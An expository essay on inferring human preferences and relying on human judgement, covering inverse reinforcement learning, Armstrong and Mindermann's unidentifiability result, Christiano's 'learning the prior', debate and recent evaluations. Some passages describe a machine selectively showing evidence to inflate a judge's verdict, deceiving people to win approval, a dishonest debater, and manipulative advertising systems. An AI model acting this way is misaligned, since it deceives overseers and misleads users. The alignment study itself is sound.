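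### Inferring a whole set of wants

Most behaviour, such as driving to work or playing a game, consists of many connected steps. Computer scientists describe what a person wants in such a task as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and what the person does as a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always has more than one member. One is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good.

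Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dealt with this by giving each reward function a credence. They use noisy choice, but the utility of an action includes everything that is likely to follow from it. For a reward function R, let Q(s, a, R) be the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The posterior is

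P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × e^(α Σ_i Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)),

where α plays the part of β. The formula assumes that the person is pursuing reward and not exploring, and that their policy doesn't change over time. It also treats each action as separate evidence about what they want, which would be a mistake for someone acting from habit.

The prior can reflect the kind of task. In many tasks most situations are neutral, so Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero. For an adventure game, they used one that links the rewards of similar situations, since whether a door is locked no longer matters once the player has the treasure. They find the posterior with a Markov chain that changes the reward function in small steps.

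They also prove that, to do as well as possible for the person, a helper should act on the average of the reward functions, weighted by credence. Suppose the observer is 65% sure that the person prefers B to A. The preferred option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, while a third option, C, is worth 0.8 either way. A helper who acts on the most probable reward function chooses B, which is worth 0.65 on average, while one who uses the whole posterior chooses C. In tests on simulated agents in randomly generated tasks, the Bayesian method recovered rewards and policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's method. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a related probabilistic method that treats whole sequences of actions as noisy choices.

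### How people read other people

People seem to use behaviour models of this kind themselves. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. They stopped each animation partway and asked the participants to rate how likely each goal was. They then compared the ratings with the posterior from a noisy-choice model in which every step carries a penalty, so the dot usually takes a short route to its goal.

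In some mazes a solid wall stood in the dot's way, and in others the wall had a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for a goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. The same path didn't count against that goal when the wall was solid. The model predicts this without a special rule, because a dot heading for that goal would seldom take the long way round if a shorter route was open.

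Baker and colleagues tried several models of behaviour. They describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly stops and runs back the way she came. She may be acting erratically, or she may have changed her mind or finished an errand, such as posting a letter. In the first experiment, the model that best fitted people's ratings gave the dot a 25% chance of changing its goal after each step.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the method to infer what a person believes. In one scenario, a student leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck, although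 none was there that day. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at once, and if he had preferred Lebanese, he would not have turned back. A model can't reach this conclusion if it assumes the student already knows where every truck is.

Behaviour can also be evidence about the world. If an observer couldn't see the second spot, and the student went around the building and didn't come back, the observer could infer that a truck was there and that the student liked it better than the Korean one. These experiments compare the models with observers' judgements, and the researchers chose the value of β to fit those judgements. The experiments are good evidence of how people infer wants and beliefs, but they don't measure how often those inferences are correct.

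### The same behaviour from opposite wants

All these methods assume that people choose roughly what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. Their observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer has to divide this policy into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases.

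For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can simply ignore the wants and produce the policy. For example, at least three explanations fit a person who always picks B over A:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| B | Picks the best option |
| A | Picks the worst option |
| Neither in particular | Picks B regardless |

All three explanations predict the same choices, so the likelihood ratio between any two is always 1, and no amount of observed behaviour changes their relative odds. An observer can predict the person without choosing between the explanations, but a helper who has to order for the person needs to choose, because the first recommends B, the second recommends A, and the third recommends either one.

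One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Solomonoff's prior does, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Take any planner and reward function that together produce the person's policy. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy.
2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a trivial explanation, such as "wants nothing, and follows this policy".
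3. The trivial explanation is therefore never more than a few lines longer than the shortest explanation of any kind.

Reversing both the wants and the planner also takes very little code, and gives an explanation with exactly the opposite wants.

However, a few lines of code can greatly change a prior. If they add 20 bits to the trivial explanation, an explanation without them starts with odds of about a million to one over it. So if the sensible explanation were also the shortest, a simplicity prior could strongly favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much longer, for three reasons. It has to specify every bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. And nobody has found a simple way to infer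 what people want from how they behave, despite a very long search.

This part is a conjecture, and it seems the weakest step. A brain presumably produces choices partly by representing what it wants, so a program that describes wants and biases separately might be the shortest description of the behaviour. The argument about reversed wants is stronger. A programmer can write "minimise" as briefly as "maximise", and a list of penalties as briefly as a list of rewards, so we have no reason to expect the shorter program to have the right wants.

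### What else an observer can use

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. One such assumption is that people rarely do the opposite of what they want. The observer in the example with the 20% prior for habit assumed this when it left out the possibility that the person wants A and picks the worst option.

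With suitable assumptions, new situations can be very informative. Suppose B was on the left all five times, and the observer suspects a habit of taking whatever is on the left. If the observer swaps the two options and the person still picks B, that habit is ruled out, and the credence that they prefer B rises from 65% to 99.8%. But this works only because the observer assumed that the habit depended on position. The test would not rule out a habit of picking B wherever it is.

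Knowing how someone reached a choice can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as confidently as if his were stronger. She bets. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will lose. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see which calculation she used, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really stood for that, but the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

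One could also ask Alice what she wants or knows. Her answer is also behaviour, and using it as evidence requires a model of how honest people are and how well they know themselves.

### Learning people's biases from data

An observer could try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming a particular bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people in small mazes where seven squares held good or bad rewards. Six of the simulated people chose without random noise. One of these planned perfectly, and the other five were biased. For example, one saw only nearby rewards, and another underestimated the risk of slipping. Six more planned in the same ways but chose noisily.

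The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, then worked backwards through it to infer the person's rewards. They first trained one version on 7,000 examples that included the rewards. A second version had no such examples but started from a network trained to plan perfectly, on the assumption that people are close to rational. A third also had none and started from scratch.

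The table shows how well a perfect planner would do if it pursued the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Assumption about how the person plans | Average over all 12 | Person with noise but no other bias |
|---|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% | 8.5% |
| Noisy choice | 79.7% | 90.7% |
| Learned, with some wants known | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 91.3% |
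| Learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning a person's biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the network trained from scratch was almost useless for inferring what people wanted, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest, even though it was the best at predicting what they would do. In new mazes with the same rewards, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from perfect planning. A model can therefore predict someone's behaviour well and still be completely wrong about what they want.

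Learning also reduced performance. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact planning program that correctly assumed this reached 98% of the best result, while the learned networks reached between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the near future, a system needs some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data. They tested only simulated people, whose biases were simpler than real ones and stayed the same from task to task.

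### Damage from a wrong behaviour model

The 8.5% in the table illustrates the harm of assuming perfect planning, since a program that does so has to explain every random slip as something the person wanted. Smaller mistakes about β also matter. Suppose someone picks B three times and A twice. With the correct β of 1, the credence that they prefer B by one unit is 73%. An observer who thinks β is 3 would put it at 95%.

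A single value of β may be wrong, because the same driver can be nearly perfect on a familiar road and almost random at a confusing junction. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) proposes letting β vary with the situation, and notes that simple algorithms for working with people often overestimate how rational people are.

Attributing the wrong bias to someone can be as bad as attributing none. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure might conclude that the student stays up late writing because it is enjoyable. A machine that reached this conclusion and tried to help might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

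A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the observer models the bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer can't tell which one it is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

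A system that influences people but leaves that influence out of its model of their behaviour can infer wants that it produced itself. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from their purchases that they really like the product.

### Priors over policies

The noisy-choice model assumes that people's mistakes are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that real mistakes tend to repeat. Suppose a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model and already knows that the person wants a short walk would still predict B on the fifth day, because under the model the earlier choices make no difference.

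Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply noisy choice to whole policies. The prior probability of a policy is proportional to e^(βJ), where J is the policy's expected total reward. Good habits are more probable than bad ones, but the observer updates on whichever habit the person shows. For example, the prior might be 73% for a habit of taking route B and 27% for a habit of taking route A, with people keeping to their habit on 90% of days. At first, the observer gives route A a probability of 32%. After seeing the person take route A for four days, the observer is almost certain that this is their habit, and the probability rises to 90%.

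There are too many possible policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns random numbers into varied but mostly sensible policies. They then simulated thousands of games with these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the earlier ones, a form of amortised inference.

The method was tested on records of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary noisy-choice model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new method did nearly as well as a network trained on many recorded human games, although it used only the player's earlier moves in a game lasting less than three minutes. Programs trained to cooperate with players simulated by the new method also played better than those trained with the noisy-choice model, though they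 were tested with a simulated human partner.

In these tests, the programs were given the players' goal, which was to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a better model of behaviour will also make it easier to infer what people want, but they leave this to future work. Such a model could also make observers less confident. If someone once chose a habit with the noisy-choice probabilities and has kept to it since, picking B five times is no more informative than picking it once. The observer's credence that they prefer B should then be 73%, rather than the 99% that five independent choices would support.

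### An imitator that asks for help

A machine that only has to act as a person would can skip the question of what the person wants. It can hold credences over models of the person's policy and imitate the person directly. The risk is that it will do something the person never would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help when its models disagree. At each step, it does the following:

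1. Rank the models by posterior credence, and keep each one whose credence is at least a small fraction α of the combined credence of that model and those ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. With the probability left over, ask the person to choose, and update on the answer.

For example, if one plausible model gives A 70% and B 30%, and another gives each 50%, the imitator picks A with probability 50% and B with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the models and never ask.

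Cohen and colleagues prove that if the person's true policy is among the imitator's models, the imitator asks for help less and less often, and events that would be very unlikely if the person were in charge remain unlikely. They illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

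The proven limit on how often the imitator asks is much weaker than this result. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^-14, which limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 2 × 10^50, far too large to constrain anything over 32,768 steps. The guarantee that the imitator keeps the true model is much stronger. If all the models start out equally probable, the chance of ever dropping the true one is at most about one in 190 million. But the true model has to be on the list to begin with, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic for a real person.

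*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why this caution matters when a machine pursues its own goal but incurs a penalty for departing from what the imitator would do. Suppose the imitator has 1% credence in a model in which the person would certainly take some strange action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator then gives the action a probability of at least 1%, so the penalty for taking it is at most 6.6 bits, which a large enough reward could outweigh. The cautious imitator gives the action zero probability if it has zero probability under any plausible model, which makes the penalty infinite.

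### Models fitted to records of human choices

In the first example, the 20% prior for habit was a guess. Large records of what people do could replace such guesses. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. They call the resulting model, Centaur, a foundation model of human cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), it predicts the decisions of some participants in the Psych-101 data set well, and its internal states seem to become more like human behaviour during training. Its creators see this success as a sign that the model works like human cognition in some respects, and propose it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* calls the achievements noteworthy but raises theoretical concerns about the model.

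Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives one reason to be cautious. If a person's choices fit many combinations of wants and biases, a model can reproduce those choices without representing the right combination, or any combination at all. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the network that predicted behaviour best was the one that failed to infer what people wanted.

A model like Centaur could still be useful as a prior over policies, because predicting a person's next choice from earlier ones only requires knowing how people tend to behave. It could estimate, for example, how many people who pick B five times will pick it again after the options change places. To infer what people want, an observer also needs to know how their wants affect their behaviour. Psychological experiments can help, because the experimenter often sets the payoffs and so has a fair idea of what participants are trying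 to get. These cases are like the 7,000 examples with known wants in Shah and colleagues' study. An observer could use them to learn how people pursue known goals, and then infer unknown goals elsewhere.

This would assume that people plan at home or at work much as they do in an experiment for points or small payments. Shah and colleagues consider even a milder version of this assumption strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks. The records also show only what people chose at the time, which may differ from what they would choose after thinking it over.

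## Letting human judgement stand in for the ideal

A machine could try to predict what a person would conclude after seeing the relevant evidence and taking time to consider it, rather than what they would choose on the spot. If it used that prediction as its own answer, nobody would have to calculate an ideal credence. This works only if the person's considered judgement is a good enough substitute for it.

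### Predicting a verdict and answering the question

Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and a machine has 60% credence that it is in box A. A judge will see the result of a test that points to the right box 80% of the time, then state a credence. The test will point to A with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. The table shows the credences two judges would state. One starts from the same 60% prior and conditions correctly, and the other relies on the test alone.

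| Test result | Probability | Credence in A, careful judge | Credence in A, judge who ignores the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to A | 56% | 86% | 80% |
| Points to B | 44% | 27% | 20% |
| Average | | 60% | 54% |

The machine should expect the careful judge to say 60% on average, which is its own credence, because a coherent reasoner can't expect evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. Predicting this judge's verdict therefore gives the same answer as judging the question directly. But if the machine reported the other judge's expected verdict, its answer would be six percentage points too low.

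A matching average doesn't show that a judge is careful. Someone who ignores the test and always says 60% also averages 60%. Someone who gives the test half its proper weight says 75% or 43%, which averages 61%.

The agreement also fails if the machine decides what the judge sees. Suppose it runs the test three times and shows the judge only one result, picking one that points to A if it can. It will have such a result 79% of the time. A judge who thinks the test was run only once will give A a probability of 73% on average, although the true chance is still 60%. A judge who knew about the selection would say 75% after seeing a result that points to A and 2% otherwise, which averages to 60%. A machine rewarded for high verdicts could therefore get them from a judge who reasons correctly but doesn't know how the machine picked the evidence.

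### When to defer

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should treat their own future credences in much the same way. His reflection principle is the same condition that Skyrms used to say which changes of credence count as learning:

P(claim | later credence in the claim is r) = r.

The principle has exceptions. Someone who knows that a drug will soon convince them they can fly shouldn't start believing it now. But it is sensible to follow the principle when the later credence comes from learning something and reasoning well about it.

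The same formula can describe deference to another person. The careful judge satisfies it, because when that judge says 86%, the diamond is in A 86% of the time. The judge who ignores the prior violates it by saying 80% when the right credence is also 86%. A machine that understood this mistake could correct for it, but would then be relying on its own model of the judge instead of adopting the judge's verdict.

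Experts who aren't sure their own credences are right are a problem for the formula. Suppose an expert has a credence of 70% in some claim but isn't certain of having weighed the evidence properly, and so isn't certain that 70% is the credence an expert should have. If you learn that the expert's credence is 70%, you become certain of a fact about the expert that the expert is unsure of, so you can't adopt all of the expert's credences, including those about the expert.

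In 2021, Kevin Dorst and four other philosophers proposed a different standard, under which you defer to someone if you would rather make any decision using that person's credences than your own. They proved that this is equivalent to always expecting that person's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

The judge who ignores the prior narrowly fails this standard. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the diamond is in A, and your credence that it is there is 60%. If the ticket costs $50, buying it yourself gains $10 on average, while letting the judge decide after seeing the test gains $20. If it costs $25, buying it yourself gains $35 and letting the judge decide gains only $34, because the judge turns it down after a result that points to B, when the right credence in A is still 27%. So someone can be well worth consulting on most decisions without deserving complete deference.

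### What the judge has to know

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, has used the two boxes to argue that predicting the judge is as good as predicting which box holds the diamond, even if the judge doesn't know where it is. The judge only needs at least as much evidence as the machine has, and at least as much time to think about it.

Human judgement would be a far more manageable standard than the ideal. If a machine chose actions by how good their consequences would be, somebody would have to say what makes a whole future good, and that future could last billions of years. That might take more wisdom than anyone has. Judging whether an action is sensible, given what the machine knows, is much easier, and people could do some of it now with help from AI assistants.

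It also deals with one odd consequence of trying to condition on all available evidence. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine considers taking its user's brain apart to update on all the information inside. The brain contains relevant evidence, and a machine that cared only about accurate credences might go ahead. But the machine wouldn't need much intelligence to predict that the user would disapprove.

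The argument depends on the judge having the machine's evidence. Suppose the test pointed to A, and the machine has seen the result but the judge hasn't. The machine's own credence is 86% and the judge will say 60%, so a machine that predicts the judge perfectly will also output 60%, which leaves out everything it learned from the test. The same happens if the machine has done a long calculation that the judge has no time to repeat. This becomes the normal case as AI systems learn from far more text and data than anyone could read.

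### Data that nobody could read

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes a way to predict what people would think if they could update on a very large dataset. Suppose an organisation has billions of questions with known answers and wants to answer new questions of a somewhat different kind. The usual approach is to train a neural network on the answered questions and apply it to the new ones. The network's answers then depend on a prior that nobody chose, since training may favour, for example, whichever solution is easiest to find. Those answers aren't what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data.

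If there were only a few past cases, the organisation could hire people to study them and answer the new questions. If there were also many new questions, people could answer a random sample, and a network could learn to predict their answers to the rest. The network would then only have to generalise between questions drawn from the same pool, while people did the harder work of applying lessons from old cases to new ones.

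When there are too many past cases to read, Christiano proposes summarising their lessons in a background text, Z, which might contain a few forecasting rules, some assumptions and estimates of important numbers. The method has four steps.

1. People rate how plausible various texts are, before seeing any of the data. A model learns to predict these ratings, which give Prior(Z).
2. People take a text as true and say how likely each answer to a single past question is. A second model, f, learns to predict these judgements.
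3. A search looks for the text with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum covers all the past cases.
4. People use the winning text to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model learns to answer the rest as they would.

The score in the third step comes from Bayes' rule. The posterior of a text is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to every past answer, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. People supply the prior and the likelihoods, and a computer adds up their logarithms, so no one has to think about more than one case at a time.

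Suppose people rate a text Z1 as 100 times more plausible than another text, Z2, but Z1 gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and Z2 gives it 0.7. Each observation then multiplies the odds in favour of Z2 by 7/6. Z1 is still slightly ahead after 29 observations, but Z2 is ahead after 30, and by about 104 to 1 after 60.

Mistakes in rating a text therefore do limited damage if the data are enough to distinguish the texts. If people had rated Z2 as 1,000 times less plausible, it would have overtaken Z1 after 45 observations instead. Mistakes in judging single cases are worse, because they recur with every case. If people misread the texts and gave each observation a probability of 0.64 under Z2 and 0.65 under Z1, Z2 would never overtake Z1, no matter how many observations they made.

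The sum also assumes that the cases are independent given Z. If the 30 observations were all copies of one report, Z1 should still be ahead by 86 to 1. Counting each copy as new evidence would repeat the mistake of the newspaper reader who counted ten copies of a story as ten reports.

### Huskies on snow

The prior matters most when the data aren't enough to choose between hypotheses. This is easiest to see in imitative generalisation, a version of the method that has been explained using photographs of dogs.

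Suppose every husky in a collection of labelled photographs is standing on snow, while some huskies in a second, unlabelled collection are on grass. A network trained on the first collection may learn that a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half shows a husky. This rule works on the first collection but fails on the huskies on grass. The rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf works on both collections.

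If both rules give the correct label on each old photograph a probability of 0.95, the sum is the same for both, whether there are a hundred photographs or a million, so only Prior(Z) separates them. Even people who don't know what a husky is find it absurd that the name of a breed should depend on the ground. They might therefore rate the rule about white pixels as 1,000 times less plausible, and that ratio would stay the same however many of these photographs there were.

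Other people then label a sample of the new photographs using the winning description, and a network learns from their labels. Asking them to label these at the start wouldn't have worked, because they didn't know the breeds.

Anyone with this problem would use a guide to dog breeds, but the method is meant for questions where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for a person to find by looking at examples. The dog example shows why a human prior might help, but it is a favourable case. People have seen thousands of objects against different backgrounds, so they have good reason to dismiss the white pixels. Their first impressions of a new area of physics might be much less reliable.

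One defence of relying on human judgement is that nothing better is available. If people who had thought carefully, with good assistance, concluded that a network's built-in preferences were better than their own, they could choose to use those instead. This is right, but it doesn't make the resulting credences close to the ideal, because they also depend on starting assumptions that someone has to choose.

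### One text or a spread of texts

An ideal reasoner would keep every text and weight it by its posterior, but the search keeps only the best one. After 30 observations, Z1 and Z2 are nearly tied, so the search discards almost half of the ideal reasoner's credence. If Z2 wins and gives a bridge a 90% chance of collapsing, while Z1 gives it 10%, the search's estimate is 90% and the full posterior's is about 50%.

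Christiano answers that Z can itself express uncertainty. A text about an epidemic might say that each infected person infects between two and three others, with every value in between equally likely. The rating of plausibility then becomes a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the credences in the text from people's prior credences, so the penalty grows as the text departs further from those priors.

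This is better than a single definite hypothesis, but the best-scoring text still doesn't exactly match the Bayesian posterior, because f judges cases one at a time. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, both are equally plausible beforehand, and ten tosses give seven heads. Bayes' rule assigns 99.98% credence to the 90% hypothesis and predicts heads with probability 0.9. The best-scoring text assigns that hypothesis only about 72% and predicts heads with probability 0.68. Scoring the tosses separately treats each one as if it might have come from a newly picked coin.

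If neither hypothesis about the coin is true, the second prediction may well be better, since seven in ten tosses landed heads. But it means that even perfect ratings and a perfect search would not produce what people would believe if they conditioned on all the data.

### Texts too large to judge

A few pages can't hold everything that a large network learns from billions of cases, so Z might have to be as long as a library, or longer, to do as well. Christiano suggested that nobody would need to read it all. Two AI systems could debate what to predict about a case, assuming everything in Z is true. Each would quote the passages that supported its side, and a person would judge the debate. A third system could hold the text and produce any passage on request.

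Human judgement can plausibly stand in for ideal updating when predicting single cases. Someone using a text to identify a dog needs only the passages about similar dogs. Rating the plausibility of the whole text is much harder, because that depends on how all its statements fit together.

Suppose a text makes 1,000 statements, each of which is 99% likely to be true. If the statements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they are the same statement in 1,000 different wordings, the chance is 99%. If two of them contradict each other, the chance is zero. A person who checks the statements separately can't tell which of these cases applies.

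Each statement may depend on too many others for people to judge the text in small groups of statements. An AI system that produces sentences can often move between two of them in tiny steps. It might start with a sentence about huskies looking like wolves, change a word or two at a time, and end with one about ripe tomatoes being red. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours but unrelated to distant ones, and there is no point where one group ends and another begins. A sentence can also have a huge number of close neighbours.

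Checking pairs isn't enough either. Take one roll of a four-sided die and two sets of three statements about it.

| Statements about the roll | Chance of each | Chance of any two together | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Someone who checked only single statements and pairs would find no difference between the two sets, although the second is impossible. In a debate about a text like the second one, a dishonest debater could truthfully say that every pair is as probable as it should be. Checking statements in threes, or in any other fixed number, fails on larger examples of the same kind.

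Researchers hoped to find out which patterns allow this kind of cheating, and to show that an honest debater could always expose it with a short reply. Nobody seems to have done so, and it may not be possible for all texts, because deciding whether a long list of statements could all be true is again the satisfiability problem. We can only hope that useful texts have a simpler structure than the worst cases.

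### Keeping up with an ordinary network

The method also has to compete with training a network on the past cases. Training the network requires one search, whereas Christiano's proposal requires searching for a text while training models of how people would rate and use it. He was fairly optimistic about the engineering but thought the last model's answers would be human-level only in a limited sense. Someone who had practised on the cases for years would probably do better than someone who had just read about them.

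Much of what people and networks learn from practice is also hard to put into words. A blind person who had to identify dogs from a written text would need instructions for calculating the edges from the brightness of each pixel. The job would be much easier with a program that already detected ears, tails and fur.

This suggests letting Z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People would no longer have to follow every step, but the notes could be wrong. A part that detects snow could be labelled "husky detector", and the network would predict the old photographs just as well. People would have to notice that this part responds to white ground even when there are no ears or fur in the picture, and rate the whole of Z as implausible. Christiano later moved away from an enormous text and towards a Z that reflects the structure of the network trained on the data. The proposal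 would then depend on people understanding large networks in detail, which is itself a difficult research problem.

Even if all this worked, the final model would only be reliable on average. Suppose it learns from N human answers and then gives 10N of its own, with a 1 in 10N chance of a disastrous answer to each question. There is about a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong in the first N answers, and a 63% chance of at least one disaster in the next 10N. Drawing all the questions from the same pool doesn't prevent this, because the fault is too rare to show up in training. Christiano accepted this and said rare failures would need other methods. He meant his proposal to get the typical answer right on questions whose answers people can't check.

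### An imagined judge

A machine can use predicted approval in two ways. It can try to bring about future approval, and deceiving the person may be the easiest way to do that. Or it can evaluate each plan by whether the person, as they are now, would approve of it. A plan to deceive them then scores badly, even though it would succeed, because they don't want to be deceived.

In 2026, a sceptic of Christiano's methods for building such machines defended this second idea by comparing it with pride. Someone who admires an honest friend, and is proud of being honest too, could trick the friend into thinking well of them and might be sure of getting away with it. But when they consider the trick, they imagine how the friend would react to it, and this puts them off before the real friend has seen anything. If people do this, then evaluating plans by imagined approval is at least compatible with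 general intelligence.

Despite the comparison, the machine still has to use a learned copy of the judge, because a person can't check the billions of plans it may consider, and the copy may be wrong in ways nobody notices. In people, too, the imagined friend can drift from the real one or approve of things that aren't good, and nothing in the process corrects this.

The other difficulty is that the judge may not understand the plan. If a machine working on a new technology considers an idea from physics that its supervisor has never heard of, a faithful copy of the supervisor has no opinion about it.

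A comparison with pride suggests a partial answer. A physicist may try to live up to a childhood hero who knew nothing about physics. Doing so affects whether the physicist reports the results honestly, but not which equations the physicist writes down. The condition about evidence is easier to meet for questions like whether someone is being honest, since a person can usually tell that a plan involves lying without understanding its technical details. But this approach would leave the technical questions to some other kind of judgement. The sceptic who made the comparison doesn't claim that it amounts to a plan for building safe machines.

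### Can models predict considered judgements?

All these proposals assume that a model can learn to predict what people conclude after careful thought. Owain Evans and others tried to test this in 2018, with the much weaker systems of the time. Slow judgements are expensive to collect, so they tested whether a program could predict them with the help of many quick ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgements from 800 people, on rough numerical estimates and on whether political statements were true. They ran several standard algorithms on the data but concluded that it had serious limitations, so the study is more useful as a guide to designing such tests than as evidence of whether models can predict careful judgements.

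Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested much stronger models on a harder kind of judgement, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is better. This question has no answer key, so they used the judgements of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

A language model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked these judgements by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

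| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance would give 50%, so discussion alone didn't bring the two pairs closer together. Only the judgements people felt strongly confident about after discussion were clearly better than chance, and these made up less than a fifth of the total.

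Judges disagree, which is a problem for any plan that relies on what "the judge" would say. Some of the researchers' disagreements came from failures to use the evidence. In 17% of all the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time and care could fix these. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Two ideal reasoners with different priors or aims could disagree in the same way, so we would have to specify whose judgement a machine should predict.

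For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, up from 48% when it reasoned for less time. The other models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. However, with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

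Some of the models' mistakes were unlike those a less experienced researcher would make. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs.

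Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models and not others. The models' written explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model can predict a researcher's preference this way without evaluating the proposals, but the method would stop working as soon as the proposals involved a technique that the researcher hadn't commented on.

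A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers spent an average of about six minutes considering each proposal alone and four discussing it, which is not much for a plan that would take months to carry out. Unlike the models, they could talk to one another and change their minds. The test therefore measures how well models predict fairly quick expert opinions, and a low score might partly reflect the limits of those opinions.

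Another way to test judgement is by its results, as *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does for experiments in AI research. It gave models eight open-ended research tasks and had them choose a series of experiments, which a separate program carried out. A model's score depends on how much computing it needed to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, needed less than half as much computing as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is large (an advantage of between 1.15 and 4.37 times).

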